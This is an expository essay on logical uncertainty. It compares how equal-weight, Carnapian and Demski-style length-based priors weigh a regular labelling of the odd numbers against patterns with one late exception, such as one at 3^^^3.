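# Logical uncertainty and patterns with a late exception: how a prior over mathematical statements weighs regular against irregular labellings of the natural numbers

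## Whether the next number will follow the pattern

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that logic or calculation settles but that a reasoner has not yet worked out. The usual example is a remote digit of pi, such as the 10^100th, which Qiaochu Yuan (2016) uses in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*. Nobody has the computing resources to find this digit in a reasonable time, and most people would give each of the ten digits a probability of about 1/10. Yet the digit has one definite value, and mathematicians have not even proved that the ten digits occur equally often in pi. The 1/10 therefore reflects the reasoner's lack of progress on the calculation rather than any randomness in the digit.

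Such probabilities can be fairly precise. Before anyone tests it for divisors, a large number N has a chance of about 1/ln N of being prime, or roughly 1 in 230 for numbers near 10^100. If the last digit shows that N is odd, the chance doubles, because no even number of that size is prime. The reasoner revises the estimate by thinking a little longer, without learning anything new about the physical world.

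Ordinary probability theory does not allow this. Probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability and respect every logical consequence. Yuan states this as three conditions: a trivial truth gets probability 1, equivalent statements get equal probabilities, and the probability of A is the probability of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B". Given the axioms, every theorem is equivalent to a trivial truth, so every theorem gets probability 1 whether or not anyone has found a proof. The correct statement about the 10^100th digit is a theorem of arithmetic, and the axioms refute the nine wrong ones. A coherent reasoner who accepts the axioms therefore gives the right digit probability 1, and someone who answers 1/10 is incoherent.

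Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory of personal probability, saw this difficulty himself. He complained that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of pi would need to compute it to obey the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Ian Hacking discusses this complaint in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* and adds that the problem is entirely general. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which defines logical uncertainty as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs, gives a reason to expect no easy solution. The full set of logical implications is too large for any computer to store, so any beliefs a computer could hold about logic must leave something out.

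### A label without a meaning

In 2013 Charlie Steiner, who then posted on the discussion site LessWrong as Manfred, posed a puzzle of this kind. Someone tells a robot that 3, 5, 7 and 11 are "odd". The robot knows no English and nobody will explain the word, so to the robot it is only a label. How confident should the robot be that 9 is "odd" too?

A labelling is an assignment of "odd" or "not odd" to each natural number, and a great many labellings agree with the four facts. The label might go to every number, or to every odd number. It might go to the odd primes, in which case 9 does not carry it. Most of the later dispute concerns just two kinds of hypothesis:

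- **R**, the regular pattern: every odd number carries the label "odd".
- **E_N**, the single-exception pattern: the first N odd numbers carry the label, the next one does not, and all later ones do.

The first four odd numbers are 1, 3, 5 and 7, so E_4 puts its exception at 9, the number in question. The label on 11 is consistent with E_4, because the pattern resumes after the exception. We assume that no even number carries the label under any of these hypotheses, so they differ only in whether there is an exception and where it falls.

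At least one known pattern in mathematics has the same shape as E_N. A smooth structure on a space is, roughly, a way of doing calculus on it. Ordinary n-dimensional space has essentially one smooth structure when n is 1, 2 or 3, infinitely many when n is 4, and one again in every higher dimension. In the comments under his post, Steiner gave the step from two dimensions to three as the sort of inference he had in mind. The pattern of smooth structures breaks at the next step, from three dimensions to four.

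### What a long run of labels leaves unchanged

Suppose the robot now learns that the first N odd numbers all carry the label, and call this evidence D_N. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the new odds between the two hypotheses:

P(R | D_N) / P(E_N | D_N) = [P(R) / P(E_N)] × [P(D_N | R) / P(D_N | E_N)]

The last bracket compares how well each hypothesis fits the evidence. If either R or E_N is true, the first N odd numbers are certain to carry the label, so both probabilities are 1 and the bracket equals 1. The odds after the evidence are therefore the same as the odds before it. If a reasoner starts out thinking R is a hundred times as likely as E_1000, a thousand regular labels leave that ratio unchanged, and the same holds for any N. D_N contradicts every earlier exception, E_0 to E_(N−1), and raises the probabilities of R and E_N by the same factor.

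Checking special cases does often teach a mathematician something. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) points out that in Shannon's theory of information, a deterministic computation adds nothing to the data it starts from. It can still reduce uncertainty about a conjecture. The philosopher David Corfield gives an example in a comment on Yuan's article. Someone is 50 percent sure of a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, then learns that the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring when the height is zero. A correct formula is bound to pass that test. Corfield puts the chance that the formula is wrong and passes anyway at 0.1, so confidence rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), about 83 percent. The check was informative because a wrong formula would probably have failed it. By contrast, E_N, which is wrong if R is true, is certain to pass the first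 N checks.

Whatever separates R from E_N must therefore be in the prior, the probabilities that the reasoner assigns before taking the evidence into account. *Gruesome predictions* (Neth, 2026) illustrates this with two emeralds, each green or blue. If a reasoner gives equal probability to none, one or both being green, then after seeing a green first emerald she gives probability 2/3 to the second being green. Nelson Goodman's artificial word "grue" applies here to an emerald that comes first and is green or comes second and is blue. If she instead gives equal probability to none, one or both being grue, the same observation leaves the second emerald with only a 1/3 probability of being green. The rule for learning from the observation is the same in both cases, and both priors initially give each emerald an even chance of being green or blue. Neth remarks that a Bayesian's policy for prediction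 is already in her prior, so she does not make up her mind after seeing the evidence.

### Three questions about the same run

"R is no better supported than E_N" compares R with one named exception. "The next label could go either way" compares a regular next label with an irregular one, and "the general law is in doubt" compares R with all the exceptions still possible. These are different comparisons, though it is easy to infer each claim from the one before.

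An invented prior shows how far apart the answers can be. Let R have probability 0.001, and let each E_k have probability 0.999/((k+1)(k+2)), so that E_0 gets about a half, E_1 about a sixth, and so on. These sum to 1, so the prior gives every other kind of labelling probability 0. After N regular labels, the probabilities are as follows.

| Regular labels seen (N) | R against E_N | R against E_N and all later exceptions | Probability that the next label is regular |
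|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 100 | 91% |
| 99 | 10 to 1 | 1 to 10 | 99.1% |
| 999 | 1,002 to 1 | about even | 99.95% |
| 9,999 | about 100,000 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 99.999% |

After 99 labels, this reasoner thinks R is ten times likelier than an exception at the next number. She also puts the odds at ten to one that an exception lies somewhere ahead, and she is 99.1 percent sure that it does not come next. These beliefs are consistent because E_100, E_101 and all the later exceptions would break the general law but leave the next label regular.

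The odds of R against E_N improve down the table only because each row compares R with a new rival that has a smaller prior. The labels do change the odds of R against all later exceptions together, because each regular label rules out one more of them. The priors of infinitely many incompatible hypotheses cannot sum to more than 1, so the combined prior of the remaining exceptions must shrink towards zero. If R starts with any probability above zero, it eventually becomes more probable than all of them combined. How long that takes depends entirely on the prior, so the guarantee is of little use at any particular N.

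Within this family of hypotheses, the chance that the next label is irregular equals P(E_N) divided by the sum of P(R), P(E_N) and the priors of all later exceptions. If R and E_N have equal priors, this chance is close to one half only when the combined prior of the later exceptions is negligible.

### Enormous numbers with short names

In the table, the prior of E_N falls steadily as N grows. Many proposals instead tie probability to simplicity, which they measure by description length, the number of symbols or bits needed to state a hypothesis in a fixed language. A standard version of this measure for numbers is the Kolmogorov complexity K(n), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs n.

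A larger number can be much simpler to describe than a smaller one. A hundred-digit number chosen by rolling a ten-sided die will almost certainly need a program of some 330 bits or more, because there is no shorter way to specify it than to list its digits. The number 10^100 is larger than any hundred-digit number but needs only a few symbols. The running example in the LessWrong discussion is 3^^^3, which takes five characters to write in Donald Knuth's arrow notation but has too many digits for anyone to write out. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat that again, so 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3^3^3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it.

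To state the exception pattern for N = 3^^^3, a reasoner needs the statement of R, some words for a single exception, and the five characters "3^^^3". Under a prior that depends only on length, the exception lowers the pattern's probability according to how long its description is, regardless of how far away the exception is.

As an extreme case, suppose the invented prior gives E_(3^^^3) the same 0.001 as R, taking the extra weight from the early exceptions. After 3^^^3 regular labels, the early exceptions have been ruled out and the later ones together weigh almost nothing. R and E_(3^^^3) are then equally likely, so the reasoner gives even odds on the next label, having been almost certain of the one before. No one will ever examine that many numbers one by one, but a proof might cover them all at once. The case still matters as a test of the prior, because a reasoner who is undecided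 after 3^^^3 regular labels seems to have missed something about patterns.

### The exchange of 2013

Steiner criticized earlier designs for reasoning under logical uncertainty, which worked by proving theorems related to the statement in question. He wrote that if such a robot is told that a claim holds for the first thousand integers, it will not even suspect that the claim holds for the 1001st, because it treats each statement as a separate black box. He proposed telling the robot the length of the label's definition. In his story, a robot told that the definition takes 14 characters puts the chance that 9 is "odd" at 65.1 percent, a figure for which he gave no calculation. At the end of the story, the questioner reveals that "odd" meant prime.

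A commenter, called the defender here, replied that a prior with this ability already existed. Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* defines a prior over theories in first-order logic, built from randomly drawn sentences. The defender argued that this prior gives a reasonable probability to a sentence like "odd numbers are 'odd'", so normal Bayesian updating on the labels of 3, 5, 7 and the rest would favour that pattern.

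The objector answered that the same prior also gives a reasonable probability to the sentence that the first 3^^^3 odd numbers are "odd", the next one is not, and then the pattern resumes. In the objector's view, this sentence and the one without an exception have very similar probabilities in the limit of low computing power, and after 3^^^3 successes it is "kind of a toss-up" what the next label will be. The objector said that anyone who disagreed should explain why with mathematics.

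The defender estimated that the ratio between the two probabilities is about 2 raised to the length of the expression "3^^^3", because a sentence's length determines how often the random process draws it. The defender added that bad behaviour would be unsurprising without computing power anyway. The objector did not accept the estimate, because how often the process draws a sentence is different from how often that sentence survives to the end. The exchange ended without agreement on what the calculation measured.

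The simplest prior gives every possible labelling equal weight. Steiner's robot, when it follows that rule, answers 50 percent for 9 whatever it has heard about other numbers. Demski's prior favours short sentences, so it gives R more weight than any exception that takes longer to state. The objector held that limited computing power removes this advantage, because contradictions then go unnoticed. Even with unlimited computing power, a prior based on length may never penalise exceptions at numbers like 3^^^3 enough, because they have short descriptions.

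Some would require the prior to meet the Gaifman condition. According to a comment in *Sphere packing and logical uncertainty*, this means that the probability of a general law should go to 1 as the range of successful checks grows. But *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that probabilities which meet this condition and give every arithmetical truth probability 1 cannot be defined in arithmetic, let alone computed. Logical inductors do not use a fixed prior over patterns. They treat probabilities as market prices, and according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the prices must leave no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk able to make unbounded profit. One can also doubt whether a run of cases is evidence in arithmetic at all, since the cases people check are nearly always the small ones.

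## Equal weight for every possible labelling

Steiner's robot answers 50 percent for 9 because it follows a rule he defended in an earlier post, *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least*. Under this rule, a reasoner short of time should deduce what it can and then apply maximum entropy to the rest, which means spreading probability as evenly as the proved facts allow. He summarizes this as "don't make stuff up". He took the idea from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that two statements should get equal probabilities if we have equivalent information about them.

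The rule does well when proofs can rule out some combinations of truth values. In the post, a robot has ten seconds to guess the last digit of the trillionth prime number and gets a cookie if it is right. It starts by giving each of the ten answers probability 1/2, because it has not yet worked out that they exclude one another. Ten yes-or-no statements have 1,024 combinations of truth values, and the rule gives each combination equal weight. A proof that at least one answer is right removes one combination and leaves 1,023. Proofs that no two answers are right together leave only ten, so each digit then has probability 1/10. Once the robot has ruled out 5 and the even digits, it gives 1, 3, 7 and 9 probability 1/4 each.

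The probability of a true statement can fall as the robot proves more theorems. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C is true, and the robot proves this in four steps. The probability of A starts at 1/2 and rises to 4/7 when the robot proves that at least one of the three is true. It drops to 2/5 when the robot proves that A excludes B, and to 1/4 when it proves that A excludes C. The last theorem, that B excludes C, raises the probability of A to 1/3, even though it does not mention A. If A is the true statement, the four theorems have left the robot less confident in A than it was at the start.

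### Why no run of labels moves the robot

The robot knows no theorem that connects one number's label with another's, so the word "odd" doesn't help it predict the label on 9. There are 2,048 ways to label the numbers from 1 to 11, and fixing the labels on 3, 5, 7 and 11 leaves 128. These form 64 pairs, and the two labellings in each pair differ only in whether 9 has the label. So 9 has the label in 64 of the 128 labellings, and the probability that it has the label is 1/2.

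The same argument applies to any finite range that includes 9 and any report about the other numbers in it. If a labelling fits the report, so does the labelling that differs from it only at 9, since the report does not mention 9. Half of the labellings that fit therefore give 9 the label. The natural numbers as a whole have infinitely many labellings, so these cannot all have the same positive probability. The equivalent is to label each number by an independent toss of a fair coin, which means that after 3^^^3 regular labels the chance of another is still 1/2.

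On this prior, R has no advantage over any exception. If we consider only the first hundred odd numbers, R and each E_N with N below 100 have probability 1/2^100. Each label that agrees with R doubles its probability, which reaches 1/2 after 99 labels. This happens only because each label verifies one more part of R. The remaining labels are no more likely to match R than they were before.

The result is no better if the robot treats the general law as a separate statement with prior probability 1/2. Suppose the robot proves that the law implies each of ten cases but has not settled any of them. The law is then true in only one combination, where all ten cases are true, and false in 1,024 others, so its probability falls to 1/1,025. Confirming all ten cases only brings it back to 1/2.

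Giving every possible labelling equal weight is a strong assumption about the labels, even though it looks modest. Among a thousand numbers, it gives a probability above 99.8 percent that between 450 and 550 carry the label. A robot that starts out this sure of a roughly even split has to treat a thousand regular labels in a row as a coincidence.

### Carnap's equal-weight measure

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap met the same difficulty in *On Inductive Logic* (1945), where he used the term "state-description" for a complete list of which individuals have which properties. A labelling of a finite range of numbers is a state-description with one property. Carnap considered giving every state-description equal weight, which seems natural before any experience, and tried it on 101 individuals. If the first hundred all have the property, two state-descriptions remain, differing only in the last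 individual. The chance that it has the property is therefore 1/2, as it would be if fifty of the hundred had it, or none. Carnap wrote that to adopt this measure would be "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future".

Carnap (1955), in *Statistical and Inductive Probability*, listed Charles Sanders Peirce and Ludwig Wittgenstein among those who had proposed giving every possible labelling equal weight as the right method of induction. He also listed John Maynard Keynes, who proposed it in one chapter of a book where he otherwise insisted on learning from experience.

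Carnap's own method gives equal weight to each possible total rather than to each arrangement. With four balls, each black or white, there can be zero to four black balls. Each of these five totals gets probability 1/5, split equally among the arrangements that produce it. After black, white, black, the fourth ball is black with probability 3/5, and after three blacks with probability 4/5. Applied to labels, the method gives probability (N+1)/(N+2) that the next label is regular after N regular ones, or about 99.9 percent after a thousand.

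A reasoner who uses Carnap's method can learn how common the label is, but cannot learn a pattern. After hearing that 3, 5, 7 and 11 carry the label, the reasoner gives both 9 and 10 a probability of 5/6. If the reasoner then hears that 4, 8 and 10 do not carry the label, the probability drops to 5/9 for every remaining number, odd or even. The method requires all individuals to be treated alike, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* reports that Carnap later restricted this requirement to individuals "of the same logical nature". He did not extend it to languages whose names for things follow a mathematical structure, as names for the natural numbers do, so his method was never meant for Steiner's puzzle.

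Carnap's examples also show that a hypothesis's probability depends on which possibilities one weighs equally. If the colours are blue and white, equal weight for every arrangement gives the hypothesis that all four balls are white a probability of 1/16. If one distinguishes dark blue from light blue, the probability falls to 1/81 without any new evidence about the balls. Carnap's own method has the same problem, giving 1/5 with two colours and 1/15 with three. He avoided the contradiction by fixing one division of properties for each investigation. He said that the choice of his method could be justified only by its consequences, not by anything in its definition.

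The same difficulty affects maximum entropy in general. In *davidad's Shortform*, a set of notes on LessWrong, davidad says that maximum entropy is a sensible rule for avoiding overconfidence exactly to the extent that the measure behind it is a sensible prior, and suggests "the principle of minimum updating" as a better name. The advice not to make things up therefore gives the robot no reason to count labellings rather than something else.

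### Revealing the length of the definition

Steiner's *A basis for pattern matching in logical uncertainty* addresses this by changing what the robot counts. When the robot learns that the definition takes 14 characters, it also learns that some written test decides, for every integer, whether the label applies.

Knowing that a labelling has a written test rules out almost every labelling, because there are uncountably many labellings of the natural numbers but only countably many written tests. Knowing that the test is 14 characters long narrows the possibilities much further. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10^28 strings of that length. The first hundred numbers alone have about 1.3 × 10^30 labellings, so even if every string were a valid test and no two gave the same result, the tests could produce fewer than 1 percent of those labellings.

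The labelling's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 93 bits, for the 14 characters, plus the length of a fixed program that interprets the notation. An arbitrary list of exceptions among the first thousand numbers takes about 1,000 bits. Labellings with arbitrary exceptions had nearly all the weight when the robot weighted every labelling equally, but almost none of them can be the meaning of a definition this short.

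A mathematician usually knows the length already, so learning it is not cheating. Someone who wonders about the trillionth digit of pi has the definition and can quickly count its symbols. She lacks only the time to work out what follows from it. One commenter objected that this was ordinary induction on sequences, for which there are plenty of tools. The reply conceded that the presentation was misleading and said that the aim was to explain how a proved result about one case can inform a guess about the next.

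A footnote to the post explains how to get from a number of symbols to probabilities. The simplest way is to apply maximum entropy again, this time to all valid rules written with exactly that many symbols. Shorter rules get more weight because there are more ways to write them at the required length. Suppose the required length is 14, there are 100 symbols to choose from, and the notation ignores whatever follows a stop mark. A rule that takes six symbols, including the mark, then has 100^8 versions, one for each way of filling the remaining eight places. A rule that takes eight symbols has 100^6 versions, so it gets one ten-thousandth as much weight.

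Steiner thought, but did not prove, that this preference for simple rules would be exponential. A notation with less room for padding would weaken the preference. He also pointed out that people do not pick their definitions at random from all those of a given length. To account for this, a robot would need a theory of how people define things, and so would need "probabilistic logic to do probabilistic logic".

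As a toy example, suppose the robot has narrowed the definition down to eight strings of equal length. Together they state four rules, all consistent with the labels on 3, 5, 7 and 11.

| Rule | Strings that state it | Does 9 carry the label? | Does 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All numbers | 4 | yes | yes |
| Odd numbers | 2 | yes | no |
| Primes | 1 | no | no |
| All numbers except 9 | 1 | no | yes |

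Six of the eight strings give 9 the label, so the probability that 9 has it is 6/8, or 75 percent. The probability for 10 is 5/8. If the robot learns that 4 lacks the label, only "odd numbers" and "primes" remain, and the probability for 9 falls to 2/3. If it also learns that 2 lacks the label, only "odd numbers" remains. Commenters on the post suggested adding such facts, but the robot that counts labellings could not use them.

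These weights are invented and do not reproduce the 65.1 percent in Steiner's dialogue, a figure he did not derive from anything. The answer "prime" does not show that his robot reasoned badly, because the robot had left a chance of about 35 percent that 9 lacked the label.

Knowing the length is less useful against single exceptions than against long lists. According to one comment on the post, by many standards the next simplest rules after "all numbers" are those that exclude a single simple number. Rules about alternating numbers come later, and there are soon too many possibilities for a computer to track. In this ordering, "all numbers except 9" is simpler than R, "odd numbers".

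Most such exceptions do not lower the probability for 9. Adding "all numbers except 4", "except 6", "except 8" and "except 10" to the toy case, with one string each, raises it from 6/8 to 10/12. Only an exception at 9 itself lowers it. If the robot instead adds one string for "odd numbers except 9" (E_4), the probability falls to 6/9, and R is then twice as likely as E_4.

### Where a preference for short sentences could come from

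Steiner returned to this preference in 2014, in *Top down and bottom up logical probabilities*. A top-down approach starts with the properties the whole probability assignment should have and defines an assignment that has them. A bottom-up approach starts with a reasoner with certain information and limited computing power, and derives the probabilities that this information supports. The maximum-entropy robot is bottom-up. A top-down designer can favour simplicity more easily, because she can build a complexity penalty into the definition without saying where it comes from.

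His top-down example was a simplified version of a proposal by the researcher Paul Christiano. It starts with a limited pool of sentences, whose probabilities must meet some consistency conditions that take little computation to check. Each sentence also gets a starting weight, which Steiner called a "pre-prior" and which is larger for shorter sentences. The final probabilities are those closest to the starting weights that still meet the conditions. A long sentence isn't necessarily improbable, because its probability and that of its negation must add up to 1, and in a state of ignorance both get 1/2. The weights matter when there are several competing options of different lengths.

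Steiner compared this with his own proposal and found that the two required much the same proofs. The main difference was the pre-prior, which made him uneasy. It is essential for guaranteeing that the reasoner learns from experience, but he could not identify what information implies that longer sentences are less likely.

His own footnote offers a partial answer. If someone has written a definition of known length, giving equal weight to all strings of that length already favours simple rules. But this relies on counting strings rather than labellings, and it does not obviously apply to mathematical sentences that nobody selected from a set of candidates.

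Under any prior, at most a million mutually exclusive rules can each have a probability of one in a million or more. Only finitely many rules are shorter than any given length, so beyond some length every rule must have a probability below one in a million. The same argument works for any threshold and requires no information about the world. However, it does not determine how quickly the probabilities fall, and a particular long rule can still be more probable than a particular short one.

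The best reply is that the same doubt applies to equal weight for every labelling. That prior assumes that labels behave like independent coin tosses, and the robot has no information to support this either. If neither prior is free of assumptions, the reasonable standard is Carnap's, and we should choose between them by their consequences. Equal weight for every labelling is then much worse, because it makes learning impossible.

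This is a good argument for some preference for short rules, but it says little about how strong the preference should be.

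## A prior that favours short sentences

A random process gives Abram Demski's prior its preference for short sentences and determines how strong that preference is. Demski started from an older prior over sequences of bits, which comes from feeding random bits to a universal computer, one that can run any program. The computer prints a sequence more often when a short program can produce it. To apply this to logic, one could number all sentences and let the bit at position n record whether sentence n is true.

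Demski gives two reasons why this fails. The bit prior does not depend on what the bits stand for, so even after it is updated on the truth of a sentence, it still gives some probability to the sentence's negation. Also, a computer cannot in general list the consequences of some axioms in numerical order, because it may never determine whether a given sentence follows from them. He therefore draws whole sentences at random and uses logic to decide which to keep.

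### Drawing a theory at random

The sentences belong to first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics. It has variables, functions, an equals sign, predicates such as "carries the label", and the logical terms "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is". A random grammar generates each sentence by selecting its kind at random and then generating its parts in the same way.

Demski leaves most of the probabilities in the grammar open. Suppose the grammar picks each of the seven kinds of sentence (an equation, a predicate with its arguments, "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is") with probability 1/7. Symbols are numbered, as in v1 or p12, and he suggests a probability of 1/11 for each digit and 1/11 for stopping. The number 1 then has probability 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121, and each further digit makes a symbol eleven times less likely.

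The sentence "for all v1, p1(v1)" requires two choices of kind and three numbers. p1 must also take one argument, and that argument must be a variable. We can give each of these two choices a probability of 1/2. The probability of drawing the sentence is then about 1 in 350 million. Putting "not" in front makes it seven times less likely.

The process builds a theory by drawing sentences forever, adding each one unless it contradicts those already in the theory. If R comes up early, the process later rejects every single-exception pattern E_N and the statement that 7 lacks the label, because they contradict R. If "7 lacks the label" comes up before R, the process rejects R and every E_N other than E_3, whose exception is at 7.

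Demski's prior probability for a sentence is the chance that it appears somewhere in the infinite theory, which can be very different from the chance of drawing it on a given attempt. For example, "7 carries the label or it does not" may take billions of draws to appear, but it is certain to do so eventually.

Every sentence is decided after a finite number of draws. A consistent theory cannot rule out both a sentence and its negation, so at least one of them can still be added, and the process eventually draws one that can. The other then contradicts the theory.

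### Why the result obeys the laws of probability

Demski requires his prior to meet four conditions:

- **P0:** if A is refutable, P(A) = 0.
- **P1:** if A is provable, P(A) = 1.
- **P2:** if A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B).
- **P3:** P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

Demski adapted them from the philosopher Brian Weatherson's article *From classical to intuitionistic probability* (2003). Together they make the probabilities coherent. For example, substituting "not A" for B in P3 shows that the probabilities of A and "not A" add up to 1.

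A refutable sentence gets probability 0 because the process rejects contradictions. A provable sentence never contradicts a consistent theory, and it has the same positive chance of being drawn each time, so in an infinite series of draws it is drawn and accepted with probability 1.

For P2, suppose the theory contains A, and A implies B. Any sentence that contradicts B also contradicts A, so the process rejects it. B therefore stays consistent with the theory, and the process eventually adds it. Since every theory that contains A also ends up containing B, B is at least as probable as A.

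P3 follows from counting theories. A theory that contains "A or B" cannot accept both negations, so it ends up containing A, B or both. A theory that contains both also ends up containing "A and B". Both sides of P3 count these theories twice.

Because P1 gives every theorem probability 1, the ideal prior gives each possible value of the 10^100th digit of pi a probability of either 0 or 1. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes coherent probabilities as the knowledge a reasoner could reach by thinking forever. Steiner's puzzle is different, because no axiom specifies which numbers carry the label. Even someone who had worked out every theorem of arithmetic would be uncertain whether 9 carries it, and the ideal prior likewise gives that statement a probability between 0 and 1.

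### Approximating a process that nobody can run

To run the process exactly, a computer would have to determine whether each new sentence contradicts the theory so far. A thorough search will find a contradiction if there is one, but otherwise it never ends, and there is no general method for deciding when to give up. According to *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, running the process exactly needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. The oracle could be used to check for a contradiction by applying it to a program that stops only when it finds one.

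In *prior over assertions*, a message to an online discussion group, Demski (2009) had already compared a logical theory to a program with a "self-destruct" command. A theory can yield many results and then turn out to be inconsistent, which cancels all of them. A computer that estimates probabilities must therefore sometimes take back weight it has already assigned, and Demski at first feared that the estimates would never settle.

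He concluded that they settle, because the computer adds each theory's weight at most once and removes it at most once. After enough time, it has classified all the N shortest theories correctly. Mistakes about longer theories can still cause errors, but the possible error shrinks as N grows.

The 2012 paper turns this into a Monte Carlo method, which estimates a probability by running a random process many times and counting the results. To estimate the probability of a sentence A, the computer keeps a count y of theories with A, a count n of theories with "not A", and a time limit t. All three start at 1. Each run goes as follows:

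1. Start with an empty theory.
2. Draw a random sentence and add it.
3. Search for a contradiction for time t, and remove the new sentence if the search finds one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the theory includes A or "not A".
5. Add 1 to y or to n accordingly, raise t by 1, and start the next run.

The estimate is y/(y + n). Beside the published pseudocode, Demski explains that a run ends when the theory includes A or "not A". Read literally, the pseudocode would also end a run on a copy of A that the search had just removed.

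Step 3, the consistency check, misses many contradictions early on. People miss contradictions too. Demski quotes the philosopher Haim Gaifman's example of the mathematician Marin Mersenne, who falsely believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime. Together with Mersenne's other beliefs about multiplication and primes, this belief implied that 0 = 1.

Demski argues that the estimate converges because every contradiction can be found in finite time. As t rises, the chance that a run ends with an undetected contradiction therefore falls towards zero. The chance that a run ends with a consistent theory does not fall, so consistent theories eventually dominate the counts. Among these, A appears exactly as often as in the ideal process. The bad early runs stay in the counts, but their effect on the estimate shrinks as more runs are added. For example, a thousand bad runs among a million can shift the estimate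 by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

The search only has to be exhaustive, so that it eventually finds every contradiction. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty A Modification to the Demski Prior* presents a variant that samples programs. The paper makes three assumptions about the variant's search, but convergence again requires only that the search be exhaustive.

The method is very slow. A run ends only when the computer draws A or "not A" word for word. With the toy grammar above, a run for "for all v1, p1(v1)" takes at least 300 million draws on average, and each draw requires its own search for contradictions.

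Under the theorem, more computing improves the estimate from Demski's prior in the long run, but nobody knows when it will be within, say, 1 percent of the true value. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* contrasts this with a later modification, the Eisenstat prior, which is almost certain to decide any sentence by a time one can state in advance.

### How the prior learns from labels

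*Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn, 2013), a note from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop, restates the process with weights that depend only on length. A sentence of L bits has weight 2^−L. If the sentence is consistent, its prior probability is at least 2^−L, because the process might draw it first, when there is nothing for it to contradict.

Suppose R takes nine symbols in a language with 32 equally likely symbols, so that each symbol takes 5 bits. Suppose the theory also starts with the axioms of arithmetic, so "odd number" already has its meaning. R then has a prior probability of at least 2^−45, or about 1 in 35 trillion. If every labelling of the natural numbers had equal weight instead, R would have probability 0.

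Even such a small probability limits how often a regular label can surprise the reasoner. R implies that the first N odd numbers carry the label, so by P2 the probability of that run is at least 2^−45 for every N. Each time the reasoner gives the next regular label a probability of 1/2 or less, the probability of the run at least halves. This can happen at most 45 times in the infinite run. By the same reasoning, at most 296 labels can have a probability of 90 percent or less. The limit does not restrict where these labels are, so one of them could come straight after the first 3^^^3.

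To learn from the labels, the reasoner keeps only the theories that contain all of them and checks what share of these also contain R. A random theory that contains R always contains every regular label, while most theories without R contain only some of them, so the share with R grows. Adding the labels as axioms at the start would exclude sentences that contradict them, but it would give R no extra probability for implying them.

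In a simplified version of the prior, R has probability 2^−45 and almost all the rest goes to labels that behave like independent coin tosses. Each regular label then doubles the odds of R against the coin tosses. After 30 regular labels, the odds are still about 1 to 33,000. After 45 they are even, and after 65 they are about a million to one in favour of R. Each regular label also rules out one more single-exception pattern.

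Demski conjectured that his prior and a prior over programs are "exponentially equivalent" for predicting sequences of bits. Roughly, this means that neither needs more than a fixed multiple of the evidence the other needs to reach the same conclusion. He gave an informal argument but no proof.

The prior handles laws with exceptions less well. Hahn describes a problem that Paul Christiano first raised. Suppose a reasoner has 10^100 logically unrelated statements and learns only that exactly 90 percent are true. Ideally, each statement would have a probability of about 0.9. Demski's process instead settles them by fair coin tosses until 10^99 are false, after roughly 2 × 10^99 tosses, and then has to make the rest true.

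Early on, while it is still tossing coins, the process tends to reach statements about numbers that have short descriptions, so each of these statements has a probability of only about 0.5. As a result, far too many of the exceptions expected under the prior fall at such numbers. R allows no exceptions, so this calculation does not apply to it, but E_(3^^^3) also has its exception at a number with a short description.

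### The defender's estimate

In the 2013 exchange under *A basis for pattern matching in logical uncertainty*, the defender argued that R is more probable than E_(3^^^3) by a factor of about 2 to the power of the length of "3^^^3", because the exception sentence has to name the number. The comment as written inverts the ratio, which would make the exception more probable than the rule, but the rest of the argument makes sense only if R is more probable.

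At 5 bits a symbol, the five characters of "3^^^3" add 25 bits, so R is 2^25, or about 34 million, times as likely as the exception pattern. This probably understates the difference, because the sentence for the exception pattern must also specify that the label is missing at one place and then resumes. If this takes ten more symbols, the extra length is 75 bits and the factor becomes 2^75, or about 4 × 10^22. Demski's language has no built-in arrow notation, so a full statement would have to define the arrows and would be longer still.

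R and E_(3^^^3) contradict each other, so whichever enters the theory first keeps the other out. If no other sentence interfered, the odds that R entered first would equal the ratio of the two drawing probabilities, or 2^75 to 1. A run of 3^^^3 regular labels fits both sentences perfectly, so it leaves these odds unchanged. If E_(3^^^3) were the only remaining alternative to R, the chance that the next label is irregular would be about 1 in 4 × 10^22. Even with the smaller factor, it would be about 1 in 34 million.

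Other sentences do interfere, but the defender saw nothing in the random process that would make either of the two more likely than the other to be contradicted before the process drew it. If that is right, the interference affects both about equally, and the ratio stays roughly the same.

But the defender did not prove this, and the bound of 2^−L does not help, because it guarantees R a minimum probability without limiting how much E_(3^^^3) can have. The exception pattern could also enter a theory because several shorter sentences, drawn earlier, imply it. The objector points to this gap by replying that being drawn first is different from being in the theory at the end.

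Still, the defender has the stronger argument about the ideal prior. Sentence length gives a definite reason to favour R by a large factor, and the objector named no specific sentences that would cancel it.

### Laws that the reasoner has not yet proved

The axioms already settle most mathematical laws, unlike Steiner's label. For example, n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n, because it is the product of n − 1, n and n + 1, and among any three consecutive whole numbers one is divisible by 3 and at least one is even. The ideal prior gives this law probability 1 before anyone checks a case. A reasoner who has not found a proof may still become more confident in the law after calculating the first five values, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120.

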